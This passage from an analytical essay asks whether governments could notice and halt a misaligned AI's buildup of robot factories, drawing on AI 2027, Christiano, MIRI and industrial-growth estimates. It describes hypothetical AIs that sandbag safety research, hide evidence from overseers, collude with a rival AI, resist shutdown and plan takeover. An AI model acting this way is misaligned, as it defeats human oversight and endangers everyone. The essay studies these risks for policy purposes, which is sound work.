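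The claim that people could stop a buildup they see is much weaker. Governments saw China's islands and North Korea's reprocessing in time to act but did not stop them. The argument also has a gap at the start, because an AI would not need to seize or secretly build anything if people gave it factories to run.

### Factories that people ask for

AI 2027, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has an ending in which robot factories spread in full view. An American company called OpenBrain trains Agent-4, a model that is better at AI research than any human and has aims its makers did not intend. The company's monitors notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety research, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover.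 A whistleblower leaks a memo about these findings, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government officials votes six to four to keep using the model.

Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. It could attempt a coup at the end of 2027 but holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug". In 2028 the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones, where they waive the usual rules and let AI plan the construction. The AIs on both sides have told their generals that the other country is arming. Some of the new capacity goes to weapons and consumer goods, but most goes to building more factories, and by the end of the year the zones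 produce a million robots a month. The rest of the world "watches the buildup in horror". In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

In this story people detect the misalignment before any robot factory exists. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the last plausible chance of human control in December 2027, before the zones open. By the time there are factories to photograph, the officials who could close them want to keep them and take advice from the AI that runs them.

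A scenario can show that such a sequence is coherent but not how likely it is. In AI 2027's second ending, which starts from the same committee meeting, the company slows down and people stay in control. The pace of robot production is another reason for doubt. The scenario's million robots a month at the end of 2028 is a rate of 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world might plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. But they assume human managers and count only humanoids, while the scenario has superintelligent planners and robots of every kind.

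Other writers reach similar growth rates without assuming misalignment. Researchers at Forethought, an Oxford research group, describe an "industrial explosion" in which AI first directs human workers, and later robots build more robots without them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates its speed from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder (2026) explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there are too few workers to staff many more factories. If machines could do the work, the economy could put far more of its output into making machines.

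Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output about once a year. Doubling would take 20 months if half the output went to people's needs, and closer to two years without fossil fuels. The first doubling of total production would take several years, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them.

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a future in which nothing obviously hostile is built. Companies and governments give AI systems goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of reported crimes. The systems get very good at meeting these targets, partly by misleading people, and human reasoning gradually loses its influence. There may never be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". In the second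 half of the essay, some systems seek influence for its own sake. They make themselves useful until society is too dependent on them to recover if many fail at once. That failure might come during a war or some other shock.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose power even if no AI plots against them. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and this reason weakens as AI replaces both. Binder makes the same argument about governments, which have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people, and Binder writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Someone watching only for a hostile AI's secret factories would not notice this loss of power.

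### What would make it harder to stop

The people watching such a buildup would often want the factories. At Mischief Reef the Philippines had nothing to gain from China's dredging, but a robot factory makes money for its owners, taxes for its government and cheap goods for its customers. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. If one American state banned such robots, investors would build them in another. If the United States and China both banned them, they would have to stop every other country from using them, and Binder expects that "someone would say yes".

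Competition would also reward owners who supervise their AI less. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, compares two investment firms with equally good AI traders. One firm checks why the AI recommends each trade, while the other follows its advice without checking. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can trade far more often. In a related talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each deployment.

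There would also be no visible adversary. In the cases where governments used force, they already regarded the builder as a rival or an enemy. An AI-run factory would belong to a familiar company with ordinary shareholders and a planning permit, so a government would have to suspect its own industry. It would have little reason to, because the systems described in *What failure looks like* would be useful and look harmless early on.

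Dependence on AI makes stopping harder every year. In the MIRI essay's hypothetical example, a hospital saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it, so switching the AI off would mean letting 100 people a week die. The essay also gives the example of Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when the American government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would endanger lives and cost tens of millions of dollars, and President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States lasted 29 hours and may have caused as many as 90 deaths.

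As a country comes to depend more on AI, a shutdown does more harm, so officials need to see a greater chance of disaster to justify one. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if they do nothing, *L* the loss in that disaster, and *C* the harm done by a shutdown that would prevent it. A shutdown is worthwhile if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If *L* is 1,000 and *C* is 1, a 0.1% chance of disaster is enough. If growing dependence doubles *C* every year, the chance must be almost 13% after seven years. Officials would then need much stronger evidence of danger than at the start, and the AI systems would have become better at concealing it.

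Christiano thinks people would eventually lose the option of stopping such a buildup. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he compares AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated the world's work. Nearly all the world's workers would then be AIs opposed to undoing the change, and together they would be far more powerful than humans and could stop anyone who tried.

The AI might also advise the officials who have to decide. In October 1962 Kennedy relied on photographs that American pilots took and American analysts interpreted. His position would have been much worse if the Soviet Union had supplied the photographs. In AI 2027, Agent-5 understands which evidence would make the oversight committee stop the project and makes sure none of it appears. Officials could ask a different company's AI for a second opinion, which would help if its faults were different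 and it had not learned to cooperate with the first. In the scenario, the Chinese AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider it a fallacy that people could simply pull the plug on a superintelligent system. The system could copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into important systems to gain bargaining power. They conclude that the only chance to stop it would be before it became superintelligent.

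### What would make it easier

At first, though, a government would be in a stronger position than any government was over the Spratlys or Yongbyon. The factories and data centres would be on its own territory, so it could send inspectors, refuse permits, seize the sites or cut off their electricity without starting a war. Governments can also act quickly on AI when alarmed. Binder mentions that the United States put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of the model's hacking abilities.

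A misaligned AI would have no deterrent at the start of its buildup. North Korea could shell Seoul long before it had a bomb, but a new robot industry could do nothing comparable. Other governments would lose this advantage if the AI gained control of an entire country. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* centres on a scenario in which an AI rules a country through human politicians, then spends about a year building robots, partly underground. The country would be most vulnerable to attack during that year. But the AI would also control any nuclear weapons the country had, so other governments would face a threat much like North Korea after 2006.

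Like the interrupted buildups of the past, a robot industry would depend for a while on suppliers that others could cut off. Humanoid robots need high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's current output would supply at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. With strong demand, production of these gears could grow 10- to 30-fold by the end of the decade, so a government would have to use this bottleneck early. Advanced chips may remain a bottleneck for longer. In AI 2027, the Taiwanese company TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in 2027.

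Observers would also learn more from a discovery than they did in the Spratlys, where they could infer only a little about one reef from a dredger at another. Copies of an AI model share the same training, so proof that a copy in one factory was working against its owners would be a reason to suspect every other copy. It might justify recalling them all, as a fault in one aircraft can ground the whole fleet.

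Finally, the stakes are much larger. Washington tolerated the islands partly because the stakes were low, whereas a misaligned AI could threaten human survival. But officials respond to the dangers they believe in, and Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experienced it. AI researchers themselves disagree. In a 2023 survey, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043.

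Governments that believe in a threat can accept enormous losses to stop it. In the spring of 2020, many of them closed schools, shops and borders within weeks to slow the spread of Covid-19. These closures are a better guide than the tribute to Edison, which would have protected nobody, and they count against the MIRI essay's view that "we can just shut it down" is a made-up option. But hospitals were already filling with patients by then, and a misaligned AI that waited until it was ready would give people no similar early evidence.

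Smaller failures might provide some warning. *What failure looks like* suggests that governments may not manage a response until there has been a clear warning shot, and that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one. Several small failures have already happened. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. These incidents led to investigations, but companies went on building stronger models.

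People might also improve their defences while the AI industry grows. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who favours technologies that help defenders more than attackers, wrote a critique of AI 2027. In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo asked him to write an alternative scenario in which such preparations quietly build up from the start. With better defences, an AI-run industry would have to grow further before it became dangerous, which would give people more time. The defences would help less if people had put the AI in charge of them.

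Most of the advantages shrink as the industry grows, while the obstacles get worse. A government that acted early would have an easier task than Kennedy had, but much less evidence.

### How much time there would be

In this section, the dangerous level is the amount of automated industry a misaligned AI would need to keep itself running and defend itself without people. Growing from 1% to 100% of that level is a hundredfold increase, or about 6.6 doublings. That takes about 6.6 years if the industry doubles every year, and about 20 months if it doubles every three months.

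The table also shows how early a government must act if its response needs 18 months to take effect, as most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would.

| Doubling time | From 1% to 100% of the dangerous level | From 10% to 100% | Latest level at which to begin an 18-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 13 years | 6.6 years | 59% |
| 12 months | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 35% |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 20 months | 12.5% |
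| 3 months | 20 months | 10 months | 1.6% |

In the slowest case, a government could wait until the industry was more than half the dangerous size. In the fastest, it would have to begin at 1.6% of that size. By coincidence, China had also built 1.6% of its eventual Spratly land, about 50 acres, when Manila first protested in April 2014. Fourteen months later, when China announced that it was finishing work at some of the reefs, it had built more than 2,900 acres. The land had doubled every two and a half months on average, and dredging at Mischief and Subi continued for several more months. In 14 months, an industry that doubled yearly would grow 2.2-fold, while one that doubled every three months would grow 25-fold.

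The yearly rate is the better guess for an industry that mostly builds itself, since it matches both Binder's estimate and AI 2027. Production can grow faster for a while if people convert existing factories. Denain and Rivière collected examples from the Second World War, when American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months, and output of tanks grew about 4.5-fold a year, doubling about every five and a half months. A three-month doubling time would be faster than every case on their list, and it is hard to see how robots could sustain it by copying themselves when a single factory takes at least six months to build. China built land so quickly because it could bring in dozens of existing dredgers. A robot industry could similarly take over car plants, which engineers can refit in six to ten months.

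Growth in AI's abilities has no such limits. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow a hundredfold in two years. So a misaligned AI might become capable of managing a large industry well before the industry existed. People would then have several years in which they could still refuse to build the industry, though the AI could be advising them throughout.

All these figures depend on where the dangerous level is, and nobody knows that. If the true level were a tenth of the official estimate, 3.3 of the 6.6 doublings would disappear. A government would lose more than three years if doublings took a year, and ten months if they took three months. An AI could also become dangerous with far less industry if it could use human workers and soldiers instead of robots, as it does in the scenario where it rules a country through politicians. The reasonable response is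 to set the limit well below the best estimate, even though that means stopping a profitable industry while it still looks harmless.

### Promising a response in advance

A government that waits until it sees the factories to consider its response loses time. Several proposals therefore try to settle the response in advance. Judging by the earlier cases, such a plan is most useful if it makes the consequences of acting easier to bear, makes someone responsible for acting, and identifies a clear jump in the danger.

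If-then commitments are promises to take a stated measure if a stated event occurs. AI companies' capability thresholds are the best-known examples, and companies have rewritten the ones that might have required them to stop. A government could apply the same idea to industry, for instance by deciding now that any factory able to run for a month without human workers must have a power switch that only people can operate and must depend on at least one part made elsewhere. This would be easy to require before such factories existed. It would also set a clear line in an otherwise gradual buildup and make a named regulator responsible for enforcing it.

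Companies could satisfy such a rule without removing the danger, for example by keeping a few workers on site who always follow the AI's instructions. A count of robots or megawatts is easier to verify but does not measure who is in charge. Legislators may also be slow to pay for precautions. The Los Alamos National Laboratory paper *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) notes a historical "deep reluctance" to spend money on protection against threats that may never materialise.

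A commitment also has to specify who decides and what happens if they disagree. In AI 2027, the government and the company agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres where anyone detects something suspicious. People then find plenty that is suspicious about Agent-4, but nobody shuts it down, because the committee has to agree that the evidence is strong enough. If the rule had required a two-thirds majority to continue using a suspect model, the six-to-four vote to continue would not have been enough. Such a rule would sometimes halt a harmless system, but this would probably be tolerable early on, when few people would depend on it.

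A shutdown also has to be physically possible. The MIRI essay points out that modern AI has no general off switch, and that nobody knows what would happen if the president ordered every AI company to shut down tomorrow. Governments could find out by requiring hospitals and power companies to keep a way of working without the newest models, and to switch those models off for a day each year. This would lower *C* in the earlier formula, so officials could justify a shutdown on weaker evidence.

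In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence between states that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that tried to dominate others through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, starting with espionage and covert interference and going as far as attacks on data centres.

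Critics object that the limit is vague and that AI advances in small steps, none of which is obviously a bid for dominance. China exploited the same weakness in the Spratlys. Bombing a rival's data centres is also much harder to accept than closing one's own. Rendall and colleagues, citing Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney among others, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They add that cyberattacks may or may not be enough. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if a rival's AI systems were evidently improving themselves very fast.

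The deterrence plan would at best work indirectly against a misaligned AI. Generous and colleagues warn that such a system "might be impossible to deter or threaten", since its motives would differ from those of any human enemy. Rivals could only threaten the government that hosted it, which might not know that anything was wrong. The plan also gives each side a reason to hide its data centres and move them underground, which would reduce the visibility that the reassuring argument relies on. Inspectors similarly lost track of Iran's uranium after the attacks of 2025.

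Treaty limits fit the historical conditions better, because agreements slowed North Korea and Iran for some years without a war. Large data centres and robot factories are hard to hide, and a treaty could limit quantities that inspectors can measure, such as chips, electricity or robots. Rendall and colleagues say the main questions are whether states could verify such an agreement and whether they would accept the monitoring.

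Any such limit would become less effective over time. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which a treaty on large data centres would not cover. The number of possible builders is also a problem. A 2020 survey they cite found 72 projects working towards artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, though few of those could have afforded today's largest data centres. They think joint safety research might succeed even if formal limits fail, because whoever first deploys a superintelligent system would be more likely to know how to control it.

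A temporary treaty could still be valuable. If it slowed an industry's doubling time from six months to two years, the period between 1% and 100% of the dangerous level would grow from about three years to thirteen. The parties would have to maintain the treaty through changes of government, which the United States failed to do with its agreements with North Korea and Iran. They would also have to negotiate and verify it themselves, without relying on AIs. In AI 2027, the United States and China sign a treaty in 2029 that their AIs proposed. International monitors confirm that the Americans have replaced Agent-5 with a new model that both countries trust, but the two countries' AIs designed that model, and it shares the AIs' aims.
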